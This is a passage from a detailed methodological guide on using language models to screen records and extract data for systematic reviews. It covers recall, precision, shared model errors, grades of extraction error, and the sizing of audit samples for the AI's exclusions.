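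In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) propose that reviewers stop screening when the screened records contain enough information to make a decision, rather than when they reach a recall target. They tested this rule on reviews of diagnostic tests. It could suit a team with one narrow question, but not a review that promises readers all the relevant studies.

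### The AI excludes and people read what it keeps

Here the AI screens everything first. People read only the records that it keeps, plus a random sample of those that it discards.

Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, further trained a small open model on 315 abstracts from their review of generative AI in computing education. They then ran it on 8,277 other records, where it found 31 of the 34 relevant ones (91%) and discarded 86% of the irrelevant ones.

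At those rates, the model would keep about 875 of the 5,000 records and discard the rest, including 22 relevant studies. A person would need 21 hours to read the 875 and a sample of 500 discards. The team could use that sample to estimate how many relevant studies the AI missed, but would recover only about three of the 22. The sample size needed for a useful estimate depends mostly on how rare the missed studies are.

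Precision figures from small tests are a poor guide to this arrangement. In Yamoah and colleagues' study, the share of records kept by the model that were relevant fell from 88.9% in a 56-record test to 2.7% in the full set of 8,277. The model got worse at rejecting irrelevant records, but most of the fall came from prevalence, the share of all records that were relevant, which was 30% in the test and 0.4% in the full set. Even at 2.7% precision, the model would have spared people 86% of the reading.

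The same thing happened on a larger scale in a trial by Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (preprint 2024, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2025). They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B on the 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library. Their development set had 800 records, made up of the included studies and 23 random exclusions per review. On that set, 66 pairs of screeners (two models, or a model and a person) found every included study when one vote was enough to include a record, and the best of these pairs had a precision of 0.458. On all 119,691 records, the precision of the model pairs was between 0.003 and 0.139.

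That drop was predictable, because about 34% of the 800 records were relevant, against roughly 0.2% of the full set. A pair with perfect recall and a precision of 0.458 on the 800 records must have kept about 61% of the irrelevant ones. If it keeps the same share of irrelevant records in the full set, its precision falls to about 0.004. A team choosing a tool should therefore look at specificity, or at the share of records that the tool keeps.

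*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) tested 515 prompts on three open models (two sizes of Llama 3, and Mistral Large) and four medical reviews. Each combination was run once with titles and once with abstracts, for a total of 12,360 runs. Average recall was 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, and average specificity was 36.6%. Prompts that included the review's selection criteria gave a better balance of precision and recall, but shorter prompts with less information about the review found more of the relevant studies. A team that wants the AI to exclude records unsupervised therefore shouldn't choose its prompt by an overall score.

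Adam and colleagues also give a formula for the share of records that the AI removes before people start, where P is prevalence:

removed = specificity × (1 − P) + (1 − recall) × P

Their best-balanced prompts had a recall of 72.2% and a specificity of 66.1%. They would remove about 3,210 (64%) of the 5,000 records, including about 70 relevant studies, which the formula counts as work saved. The abstract gives the reduction as 34.5 to 37.5%, but that appears to be the share left to read, because the reported saving of 8.4 to 8.8 weeks matches a removal of 62.5 to 65.5%.

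### Two models decide and people settle disagreements

Using two models resembles double coding, and it needs the least human work if the models mostly agree. But no one reads a record that both models discard, so this approach depends on the models making different mistakes.

If people check only the records on which two AI runs disagree, they can miss many relevant studies. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions, and the two runs agreed on 91.7% of the records. People would have had to settle only the other 8.3%, which is 415 of 5,000 records and about six hours' work. But both runs missed the same 40 eligible records, compared with about 9 if their errors had been unrelated. At that rate, the review would lose 32 of its 250 relevant studies because people would check only the disagreements.

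Models from different developers share fewer errors but disagree more. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 missed the same 21 eligible records, still more than the 13 expected. By the researchers' counts, the two disagreed on more than a third of all records. In a review of 5,000 records, a person would have to read about 1,900, which takes 29 hours and offsets much of the labour the second model was supposed to save.

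Shared errors also mean that models can agree closely while missing many relevant records. Huotala and colleagues compared nine models on all 34,528 of their records. The models' average agreement was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, yet they missed about half of the relevant records. They agreed partly because they made the same mistakes, and Huotala and colleagues point to overlapping training data as a likely cause. Models that read an ambiguous criterion in the same way will also exclude the same studies.

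A second model that sees the first one's answer doesn't help much in finding relevant studies. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) had a "critic" model review the decisions and stated confidence of an "actor" model, using pairs of GPT-5 and Grok models. The pairs' confidence scores matched their accuracy much better than a single model's did, but the pairs found only slightly more relevant studies. In the larger of the two test reviews, with 7,741 abstracts, most single models missed many of the 71 included studies.

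Two recent reviews used this arrangement in practice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026) used two Llama models, run locally. On a hand-labelled sample, Llama 3.3 found 67.5% of the relevant records and Llama 4 Scout found 80%, so people resolved disagreements and low-confidence cases.

Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, used DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Large independently to screen studies of student course evaluations. The pool labelled for inclusion had 1,105 records with abstracts. A person checked 303 of these and dropped 223, while the other 802 went forward without that check. The second author then coded a sample of 221 records from the same pool. That sample can be used to estimate how many irrelevant records got in, but not how many relevant ones the models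 discarded, because those were never in the pool.

### Test reviews that the models may have seen

Many of these tests use published reviews, so memorization may have raised some of the scores. Sanghera and colleagues used reviews published in August 2023, but the training data for one of their models, Llama 3 70B, runs to December 2023. Adam and colleagues avoided this problem by using only reviews published after their models' training data ended. Figalová and colleagues tested on their own unfinished review.

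None of these studies measured how much prior exposure raises a model's score, but two results suggest that exposure doesn't guarantee a high one. The 24 reviews that Huotala and colleagues used all date from 2023 or earlier, yet the newest models still missed more than half of the relevant records. Godhwani and Benrimoh used two reviews, and the models did worse on the one that was already published. Neither result isolates the effect of exposure, because the reviews differ in other ways.

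Choosing recent reviews doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an updated review contains most of the studies from its previous edition, which a model may have seen. That applies to the updates in Cochrane's CESAR study, though the newly found records should be unaffected.

### Why a good average is not enough

Covidence, which makes review software used by thousands of teams, built a feature that automatically marked records as ineligible. It surveyed users and set a minimum recall of 98%. The feature averaged 98.6%, but Covidence decided not to release it because recall in individual reviews ranged from 65.7% to 100%. In the 5,000-record example, a team would lose three or four relevant studies at the average recall and 86 at the lowest.

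Results also varied widely across the 24 software engineering reviews, where the models missed 18% to 85% of relevant records. The choice of review affected the results more than the choice of model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) reports a narrower spread across five health reviews, with recall of 90 to 100% for Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 77 to 89% for Qwen 2.5. A team can't tell from a published average where its own review will fall, which is the practical reason to validate the models within the review.

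Covidence's *Beyond evaluation* explains the decision with a matrix of two ratings, the worst-case impact of an error (none, moderate or catastrophic) and the level of human oversight. Reviewers have "full control" if they make every decision themselves, "decide" if they accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and "oversee" if the AI decides and they audit afterwards. The more serious the error and the weaker the oversight, the better the model has to perform.

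For example, Covidence rated a wrong suggestion about who sponsored a study as a moderate error, and reviewers accept or reject each suggestion, so the model needed only medium performance. Medium means about as good as two independent reviewers who reach consensus. The model passed, and Covidence released the feature. Covidence rated a wrong automatic exclusion as catastrophic, and automatic exclusion had the weakest oversight, so it needed very high performance, which means doing better than two reviewers who reach consensus.

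Covidence justifies the higher bar by arguing that human errors vary, while an AI tends to repeat a misunderstanding across many records. The 40 eligible records that GPT-5.4 missed twice fit that argument, although the Cochrane Crowd trial showed that people also tend to misjudge the same abstracts.

One weakness of the matrix is that it rates the worst case, so it treats every wrong exclusion as catastrophic, whether a review has 5 studies or 500. Covidence also gives ranking as an example of a task where errors have no material impact, since a reviewer still makes each decision. But if reviewers stop before the end of the list, a bad ranking can lose a study just as a wrong exclusion can.

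Under the matrix, the AI decisions that most need a human check are exclusions that would otherwise be final. When a person codes every record and either vote is enough to keep it, the AI can't exclude anything alone, and a model about as good as one human screener is useful. In the other arrangements, nobody reads some of the records because of how the AI ranked them or because it excluded them. Current evidence doesn't support leaving records unread by default in a review whose conclusions could depend on one study, because recall varies so much between reviews. A single human screener misses about 13% of relevant studies, so for a rapid review that would otherwise rely on one, an AI coder that does clearly better on the team's own records may be the safer choice.

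## Data extraction and study coding: which AI answers people must check

Data extraction requires dozens or hundreds of answers about each study, whereas screening requires one decision per record. In the extraction study by Gartlehner and colleagues, six working reviews needed 9,341 data items from 63 studies, about 148 per study. The average ranged from 42 items per study in a review of tobacco prevention to 466 in one of heart disease counselling.

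A wrong number of deaths can reverse the result of a meta-analysis, while a misspelled journal name has no effect on it. Extraction errors are easier to find later than wrong exclusions, because the value stays in the data table and anyone can compare it with the article. The exception is a value that the AI overlooked and recorded as "not reported", because the table then has no value to compare.

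Some answers also depend on others. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 children's trials. It lists 70 fields per study, 26 of which depend on another field. If the AI picks the wrong primary outcome, the time point and result it records for that outcome will be wrong too. A person who checks the primary outcome first can catch all of these errors at once.

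### Three grades of error

CESAR uses three grades for extraction errors. Gartlehner gives the definitions, and the examples here show how they apply.

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Makes the data substantially wrong and could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it | The AI swaps the results of the treatment and control groups |
| Moderate | May affect how people interpret the data but doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion | The AI rounds a standard deviation incorrectly |
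| Inconsequential difference | Most likely changes nothing | One extractor lists a trial's entry criteria in more detail than the other |

Suppose 12 of 100 patients died on a drug and 20 of 100 on placebo. The risk ratio is 0.60, so the drug cut deaths by 40%. If the AI swaps the groups, the ratio becomes 1.67 and the drug appears to raise deaths by 67%. All four numbers are in the article, so a person who only checks that each number exists will miss the swap.

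An error's grade depends on how the review uses the number. In the talk *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner (2024) showed that a human extractor had entered a standard deviation of 11.1 as 1.1. He graded the error minor, an older term for moderate, because the number only described how long patients had been ill. The same error in an outcome would be major. A standard meta-analysis weights each study by the inverse of its variance, so standard deviations ten times too small in both groups would give the study about 100 times its proper weight.

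### The AI extracts and a person verifies every item

Teams can combine people and AI in three main ways, which differ in how an error gets through.

| Arrangement | What people do | An error survives if |
|---|---|---|
| The AI extracts and a person verifies | Check every item against the article | the verifier overlooks it |
| A person and an AI extract separately | Extract everything once, then settle the differences | both make the same mistake, or the person settles a difference wrongly |
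| The AI extracts alone and people check a sample | Check a random share of the items | it falls outside the sample, or the checker overlooks it |

The best evidence on AI extraction with human verification comes from the study by Gartlehner and colleagues. In one team, a person extracted the data and another person checked them. A second team wrote prompts, had Claude extract the same items and had a person check the output. Adjudicators who didn't know which team had produced which data compared the two sets. Where these differed, they went back to the article, graded any error and corrected the reference standard if the human extraction was wrong.

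The abstract gives the main results. Gartlehner (2025) broke the errors down by type in a later talk with the same title as the 2024 one.

| | AI extracts, person verifies | Person extracts, person verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of available data correctly extracted | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data assigned to the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
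| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The two processes were about equally accurate, and the one with AI took 41 minutes less per study. But in the review of nerve blocks for pain after chest surgery, the AI-assisted team was slower, taking a median of 85 minutes compared with the human team's 60.

Both processes left errors in the data. A major error rate of 2.5% over 148 items means nearly four major errors per study, even after a person has checked the data. The true rates may be higher, because the adjudicators went back to the articles only where the two teams differed, so a mistake that both teams made could have been counted as correct.

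The 91% is the joint result of Claude and the person who checked it, so it is weak evidence of how Claude would perform alone. The human team used one extractor and one verifier, whereas Cochrane requires two independent extractors for outcome data. In Gartlehner's summary of earlier studies, error rates were 34 to 36% for a single extractor, 16 to 24% when a second person verified the data, and 14 to 16% for two independent extractors. The study therefore supports using AI as the first extractor when a person verifies its work, but it doesn't show that this matches two people extracting data independently.

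Missed data was the most common error in both teams, and a verifier who checks only the filled cells will overlook it. A number may take seconds to verify, but to verify "not reported" a person has to search the article for data that may not be there.

*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found a similar time saving in two health reviews. Extraction, including human review, took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by people working without AI. The model's answers agreed with human extraction on 91% of items in one review and 89% in the other.

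### A person and an AI extract separately

When the AI serves as the second coder in double coding, the team saves the second extractor's time but not the first's. A person still reads every article independently and looks for each number before seeing the AI's answer, which makes them less likely to accept a plausible wrong one.

In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) took 11 trials at random from their own unfinished review of exercise to prevent falls, asked GPT-4o 22 questions about each, and compared the answers with data that two people had extracted and agreed on. Two researchers each ran all the questions from separate accounts. Across the two runs, 92.4% of answers were correct and 5.2% contained false information.

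The title's claim rests on a scale that Jensen and colleagues set in advance. A model qualified as a second reviewer if 80 to 99% of its answers were correct and fewer than 10% were false. To qualify as the only reviewer, it had to answer every question correctly, a standard that the human extractors in Gartlehner and colleagues' study would have missed by a wide margin. Jensen and colleagues scored GPT-4o against the finished human data and didn't pair it with a person, so their study doesn't show how many errors the two would leave together.

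In a small earlier test that Gartlehner described in the 2024 talk, Claude 2 extracted 160 items from ten drug trials and made six errors. One was major, because Claude invented data for a treatment group. The comparison also revealed 21 minor errors in the human data, including the standard deviation of 1.1, even though the human extractors had taken extra care because their data were to serve as the reference standard.

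A person and an AI can extract different data without either making an error. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the adjudicators sometimes found that neither team was wrong, because the definition didn't specify whether to extract results for everyone randomised or only for those who followed the treatment as planned, and each team had chosen differently. Fixing the definition prevents the same disagreement in every later study. Verification mostly lacks this benefit of separate extraction, because a verifier who sees a correct number from the article has little reason to ask whether the codebook calls for a different one.

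### The AI extracts alone and people check a sample

Checking a sample of the AI's answers leaves most errors in place. Suppose a meta-analysis uses 300 numbers and the AI gets 2% of them seriously wrong. That makes six serious errors, and a check of 60 numbers chosen at random will find about one of them.

Some teams hope to reduce checking by running several models and having people review only the answers on which the models disagree. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in children, with 48 fields per study. The two runs cost $3.22 in total, and each took at most 36 minutes. Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 fields (82%).

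In another 43 fields, both models were wrong or both gave an incomplete answer. A person who checks only the fields where the models disagree would miss these errors wherever both models gave the same answer. The article's text reports that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but the counts in its results table add up to 339 fields, or 88%. The lower figure is safer for planning.

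Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They sorted 22 fields by how much interpretation each needed, then used four models (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) to extract those fields from each of 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. All four models gave the same answer on 910 items, just under half of the total.

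| Complexity of the field | Items on which all four models agreed | Share of those that matched the expert answer exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 524 | 96.6% |
| Medium | 365 | 73.2% |
| High | 21 | 38.1% |

Exact matching counts "DL" and "deep learning" as different answers unless someone has set a rule for the abbreviation. When reviewers judged answers by meaning, the share of unanimous answers that were correct rose from 85.8% to 95.3% overall. The figures for medium and high complexity therefore overstate the errors, and the last row is based on only 21 items. Even so, unanimity was good evidence that an answer was correct for simple fields but weak evidence for the others.

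Sanlier and colleagues estimate that a team could cut its reviewing effort by about 59% if it accepted unanimous answers, quickly verified those on which three models agreed and fully reviewed the rest. This assumes a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full one, but the saving would still be about 54% if it took half. The bigger concern is that nobody would check the 910 accepted answers, 43 of which would be wrong even when judged by meaning.

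Running one model twice is an easier check. When researchers repeated the Claude 2 test four weeks later, it made about as many errors as before, but all except one were in different fields, so comparing the runs would have exposed nearly all of them. In GPT-5.4's screening, by contrast, two runs missed the same 40 eligible records. This may be because many extraction errors are slips, whereas a screening model applies the same reading of the criteria every time. But the Claude test had only about a dozen errors, too few to establish this.

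### Facts that the article states

Models do best when the article states the answer once, in plain words. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro got every study characteristic, such as the first author, journal and study design, right. In Jensen and colleagues' test, two runs of GPT-4o agreed on 98% of general information.

An overall accuracy figure can therefore be high because the form has many fields that are easy to fill in. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, criticise a trial that reported 100% accuracy for a tool built on OpenAI's o3 model. The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled in seven fields, such as the time, place and a short summary. Most readers could fill these in from the abstract, and none was an effect estimate or a denominator. A team that reads a published accuracy figure should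 first check which fields it covers.

When a trial didn't report an item, GPT-4o gave false answers more often, and its two runs agreed only 77% of the time, compared with 98% for reported items. Jensen and colleagues had tried to prevent false answers by first asking whether the study collected the data, but GPT-4o still invented some answers. Requiring the AI to quote the passage behind each answer, as Cochrane advises human coders to do for judgements, makes invented values easier to spot.

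### Numbers in tables and figures

Outcome numbers are harder to extract because one table may contain several groups, time points and analyses, and the AI has to choose the right cell. In Jensen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's two runs agreed on 79% of outcome items and on at least 95% of items in each of the other three categories. Vivekanantha and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-4o did well on many fields but scored only 0.22 to 0.50 on complex efficacy and side-effect data, using a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

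If an AI coder takes a number from the wrong table cell, the number will appear in the paper but mean something else. A verifier should therefore check the number, whether it counts patients or events, its row and column headings, the group and the time point. When a result appears only in a graph, the extractor has to estimate it from the axis, and two careful people will get slightly different values. A second reading by a person is worth the time for these results because there is no printed number to check against.

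### Numbers that someone has to calculate

Articles often report results in a form that the meta-analysis can't use directly. Suppose a trial reports a risk ratio of 0.75 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.94, and the reviewers need the standard error. Risk ratios are analysed on a logarithmic scale, and a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the calculation is:

standard error = (ln 0.94 − ln 0.60) / 3.92 = 0.115

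An AI that skips the logarithms gets 0.087, which looks just as plausible but would give the trial about 1.7 times its proper weight. Gartlehner's 2025 talk recommends prompts that list these steps in order, starting with checking whether the estimate is a ratio.

Calculated values are also harder to verify, because they don't appear in the article. In one of Gartlehner's examples, Claude reported 17 women in a trial's placebo group. The article gave only the number of men, and Claude had subtracted it from the total. The answer was legitimate, but a verifier who searched the article for "17" might not have found it. It's safer to have the AI extract only printed numbers, with their locations, and do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet or statistical package. People can then verify each input, and the calculation is the same for every study.

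### Risk of bias and other judgements

Risk of bias is the most studied judgement in this field, and people agree poorly on it. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites earlier estimates of agreement between human reviewers that range from 16% to 81%. AI does worse on risk of bias than on extraction. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 comparisons of AI with people, published up to January 2025, and found a median error rate of 14% for extraction and 27% for risk of bias.

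Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, compared four models from spring 2025 with published human ratings of 200 trials. Half of the ratings used Cochrane's original tool, RoB 1, and half used its 2019 replacement, RoB 2, which has more detailed rules. Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for RoB 1 and from 0.06 to 0.13 for RoB 2. Trained people typically agree with each other at only 0.15 to 0.20 on RoB 2, so a model could hardly have scored much higher against human ratings. Most of the models also rated the majority of trials as having at least some concerns, a larger share than in the human ratings.

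Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, help separate a model's errors from human disagreement. They compared three sets of RoB 2 ratings for 50 trials from 50 meta-analyses: the original reviewers', those of a new panel that hadn't seen the original ratings, and ChatGPT-o3's. The original reviewers rated 12% of the trials at high risk, the panel 22% and o3 34%. The panel and the original reviewers gave the same overall rating to only 54% of trials, while o3 matched the panel on 46% and the original reviewers on 36%.

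Some of o3's apparent strictness may be justified, since the new panel was also stricter than the original reviewers. But o3 found only about half of the trials that the panel rated high risk, so it was not just stricter than the panel. The choice of rater matters because many reviews repeat their main analysis without the high-risk trials. In this sample, that would remove 6 trials under the original ratings and 17 under o3's.

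These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, but better models alone won't solve the problem because there is often no agreed right answer. A person should rate each study before seeing the AI's rating. The AI can then act as a second rater, with any disagreement prompting another look at the article.

### Categories that the reviewers invented

Many reviews, especially in education and social policy, sort studies into categories that the reviewers define, such as "student-centred" teaching programmes. No article states its category in the reviewers' terms, so the AI depends entirely on the codebook's definition.

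In an early study of appraisal checklists, AI help quickly became less useful as the task required more judgement. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on three checklists. PRISMA covers how completely a systematic review reports its methods, AMSTAR covers how rigorous those methods are, and PRECIS-2 covers how closely a trial resembles routine care. The study compared the models' answers with human consensus. It also tested pairs of one person and one model, leaving an answer undecided when the two disagreed.

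| Checklist | One person, accuracy | One model, accuracy | Person and model, accuracy | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 63–70% | 89–96% | 25–35% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 53–74% | 91–95% | 27–30% |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 38–55% | 80–86% | 71–76% |

A second person would have had to check about a third of the PRISMA and AMSTAR ratings or fewer, but nearly three-quarters of the PRECIS-2 ratings, so the model saved little work on PRECIS-2. All five models are now obsolete, but Sanlier and colleagues found the same pattern with four much newer ones. Those models agreed poorly on how each study defined the correct diagnosis and what type of validation it used, questions that require reading several parts of an article together.

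Accuracy also varies by subject. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that single models extracted 82% of items correctly from clinical studies and 72% from social science studies. The gap could come from social science's frequent use of invented categories or from its less uniform reporting.

The usual codebook pilot matters most for such categories. If two people often disagree on one, an error rate for the AI would mean little because the reference standard is unsettled. If they agree, the AI can replace the second coder, but one person should still code each study.

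### Sampled checks or item by item

How much checking a field needs depends on how often the AI gets that kind of field wrong and how a wrong answer would affect the review. CESAR's limits on major errors apply to extraction as a whole, so reviewers can't use them to judge either factor for a single field.

| Type of field | Check needed |
|---|---|
| Stated facts that only describe the study, such as country or journal | A random sample, if the AI does well on it |
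| Stated facts that the analysis uses, such as dose or length of follow-up | Every item |
| Outcome numbers from tables or figures | Every item, including its group and time point, with a second independent extraction by a person for the main results |
| Calculated values | Every input, with software doing the calculation |
| Risk of bias | A person rates every study, with the AI as second rater |
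| Categories that the reviewers invented | A person codes every study, with the AI as second coder once two people agree on the definition |
| "Not reported" in any field that the analysis uses | Every item |

The same field can need different checks in different reviews. Country is descriptive in most reviews, but if the team plans to compare rich and poor countries, an error in that field can put a study in the wrong group. The protocol lists the planned analyses, so the team can mark the fields those analyses use before extraction starts.

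Checking by field takes much less work than checking everything. In a review of 60 studies with 148 items each, where 30 items per study are used in the analysis or need judgement, people would check 1,800 items individually and sample from the other 7,080, instead of checking all 8,880.

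## Drawing an audit sample that can support a claim

If people don't review all of the AI coder's decisions, the team needs an audit sample, which is a random sample of the unreviewed decisions for people to code again. A good audit lets the team make a specific claim, such as that the AI found at least 90% of the relevant studies. The strength of that claim depends on how the team drew the sample and how many relevant records there were to find.

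### The procedure in order

1. Develop the prompt on one set of records. People code these records first, and the team rewrites the prompt until its answers match theirs well enough.
2. Freeze everything that could change an answer, including the prompt, the model version, the settings and the number of records per request. The team also decides now how to count records that the AI fails to classify. Treating them as inclusions is the safe choice, because a person then reads them.
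3. Draw a fresh random sample from records that played no part in step 1. The team uses a random number generator and keeps its seed, so that others can redraw the same sample.
4. Have people code the sample without seeing the AI's answers. If the sample contains only records that the AI excluded, the coders know its answer to every one, so the team should shuffle in some that it kept.
5. Compute recall with an interval around it.
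6. Apply a rule that the protocol fixed in advance, such as "the AI's exclusions stand if the lower limit for recall is at least 85%". The protocol also states what happens if the AI fails.

Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, recommend much the same sequence for a team deciding whether to use a model in its own review. They examined 29 papers that tested language models on screening. Only seven reported any measure of uncertainty, and three of those did not specify how they calculated it.

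Step 4 assumes that the people are right. A team can recheck the records on which the AI and the people disagree, but Metzendorf (2026), in *Developing, using, and evaluating the next generation of DESTs to produce AI-Powered*, a presentation of the DESTINY project, warns that this makes the AI look better than it is. Nobody rechecks the records that both got wrong. If the team instead leaves the human mistakes in, the AI looks worse than it is. Having two people code the whole sample independently reduces both problems but doubles the reading.

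### Developing prompts in batches

Nobody knows at the start how many records they will need to develop a good prompt. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025) worked this out as they went in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model to screen*. Their regularly updated review covers drugs that act on dopamine as a treatment for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure in depression. People had already screened its 12,984 records, so the researchers could compare GPT-4o's answers with human decisions.

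They began by reserving all the records for testing, then moved some at random into a development set, first 45 and then batches of 200. Relevant records were rare, so they filled the first batch of 200 with 50 relevant and 150 irrelevant ones. They tested prompts on 50 records at a time and accepted a prompt only if it found every relevant record. They stopped after 1,045 records and ran the final prompts on the 11,939 that remained.

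GPT-4o kept all 60 of the remaining studies that ended up in the review. It matched human decisions on abstracts less well, excluding 25 of the 290 records that people had sent to full-text reading and, in one of two later updates, 5 of 12. All of these excluded records failed at full text, so recall depends on which human decision the team counts as correct. Final inclusion is the better standard for an audit. Any record that people would keep on its abstract therefore needs a full-text check before its exclusion counts as a miss.

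DESTINY has turned this approach into a general procedure. The team develops a prompt on one batch of records, then tests it on a new batch. If the result is poor, the team adds the new batch to the development set and keeps revising the prompt. If the result is good, the team draws a final set of unused records and measures the prompt's performance on that set alone. Small batches also make the test more realistic, because a prompt developed on thousands of coded records shows little about what a team could achieve with the few hundred it has time to code.

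The performance figures leave out the time spent developing the prompts. Homiar and colleagues estimate that refining them took 30 to 40 hours of researcher time. One person can screen 5,000 abstracts in 75 hours, so for a review of that size, refining the prompts would take about half as long as screening. Homiar and colleagues expect later reviews to need less time, and newer models may also reduce it. The development time is more worthwhile when a review will be updated, since their updates reused the same prompts without further development.

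### Why reusing test records flatters the result

Suppose a team writes 20 prompts, each of which would find 90% of relevant records in the long run, and tests them all on the same 40 relevant records. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, there is an 81% chance that at least one prompt finds 39 or all 40. The team picks that prompt and reports a recall of at least 97.5%, although the prompt is no better than the other 19. On new records, its recall will fall back to about 90%. Real prompts for the same task share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but picking the best scorer still biases the reported recall upward.

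Rewriting a prompt to fix errors on particular records causes the same problem. A rule such as "count phenelzine as a dopamine drug" may correct one record in the development set without improving the coding of the rest of the search results.

Fresh batches help only if the team doesn't keep drawing them until one gives a good result. A batch of 200 records with 5% prevalence has about 10 relevant records. A prompt with 90% recall will find all 10 about 35% of the time, and has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in three batches. DESTINY therefore calls for a final set that the team uses only once, but acknowledges that a team whose prompt fails this test has no clean way to try again without correcting for repeated testing.

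When a team has already mixed the two sets, it can at least recompute its results without the development records. Figalová and colleagues repeated their main analyses after leaving out the 28 records they had used to train the human screeners and test prompts.

### What a 10% audit of exclusions can show

Suppose an AI coder screens 5,000 records and excludes 4,600. People read the 400 it kept and confirm 95 relevant studies. They then audit a random 10% of the exclusions (460 records) and find no relevant studies.

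It is tempting to report a recall of 100%. But every study that the AI missed had a 90% chance of falling outside the sample. If the AI missed M studies, the chance that the audit finds none of them is about:

(1 − sampled share)^M

If the AI missed 10 studies, the chance that the audit finds none of them is 0.9 to the power 10, or 35%, so an audit that finds nothing is quite compatible with 10 misses. The chance is 5.2% with 28 misses and 4.7% with 29. By the usual convention, the team can rule out a number of misses only if the audit would find none of them less than 5% of the time, so it can rule out 29 but not 28. This is a one-sided 95% limit, which is suitable because only the worst case matters here. If the AI did miss 28, its recall was 95 out of 123, or 77%.

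If the audit finds one relevant study, it represents about ten, because the team read a tenth of the pile. The best estimate of recall is then 95 out of 105, or 90%. The upper limit on missed studies rises to 45, and the lowest plausible recall falls to 68%.

The table gives the same calculation for other audit sizes. The reading time is for one person at 0.9 minutes per abstract.

| Exclusions audited | Reading time | Most that could be missed if the audit finds none | Lowest recall | Most that could be missed if it finds one | Lowest recall |
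|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 (5%) | 3 hours | 58 | 62% | 92 | 51% |
| 460 (10%) | 7 hours | 28 | 77% | 45 | 68% |
| 920 (20%) | 14 hours | 13 | 88% | 21 | 82% |
| 1,810 (39%) | 27 hours | 5 | 95% | 10 | 90% |
| 2,300 (50%) | 35 hours | 4 | 96% | 7 | 93% |

These limits assume that the auditor recognises every relevant study. If a lone reader misses 13% of them, as volunteers did in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, the 77% limit falls to about 75%. It falls further if the reader tends to overlook the same studies as the AI.

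### Working out the size from the claim

A team can start with the recall it wants to claim and calculate how many records to audit. With 95 confirmed studies, a recall of 95% allows 5 misses (95 found out of 100), so the audit must be large enough to rule out 6. If 6 studies were missed, the chance that the audit finds none of them must be 5% or less. The unread share can therefore be at most 0.05 to the power 1/6, which is 61%. The team must audit at least the other 39%, or about 1,810 records.

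Including the 400 inclusions, each reader then reads 2,210 records instead of 5,000. This smaller workload is enough only if the audit finds no missed studies, and even a very good AI coder will often fail that test. If the AI missed only 2 studies, a recall of 98%, an audit of 1,810 exclusions would find at least one of them 63% of the time. The lower limit for recall would then be 90%, so the AI would fail a 95% rule despite its true recall of 98%. To show 95% recall after finding one missed study, the team would need to audit nearly 2,700 exclusions, or 58% of them.

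A review with about 100 relevant studies therefore can't demonstrate 95% recall without a large audit. Lower targets need much smaller ones. If 95 studies are confirmed and the audit finds no missed studies, it takes about 1,100 audited exclusions to show 90% recall and about 540 to show 80%. Madeyski and colleagues give a lower limit above 80% as an example of a passing result, and the 10% audit above narrowly fails it even though it found no missed studies.

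### Counting relevant records

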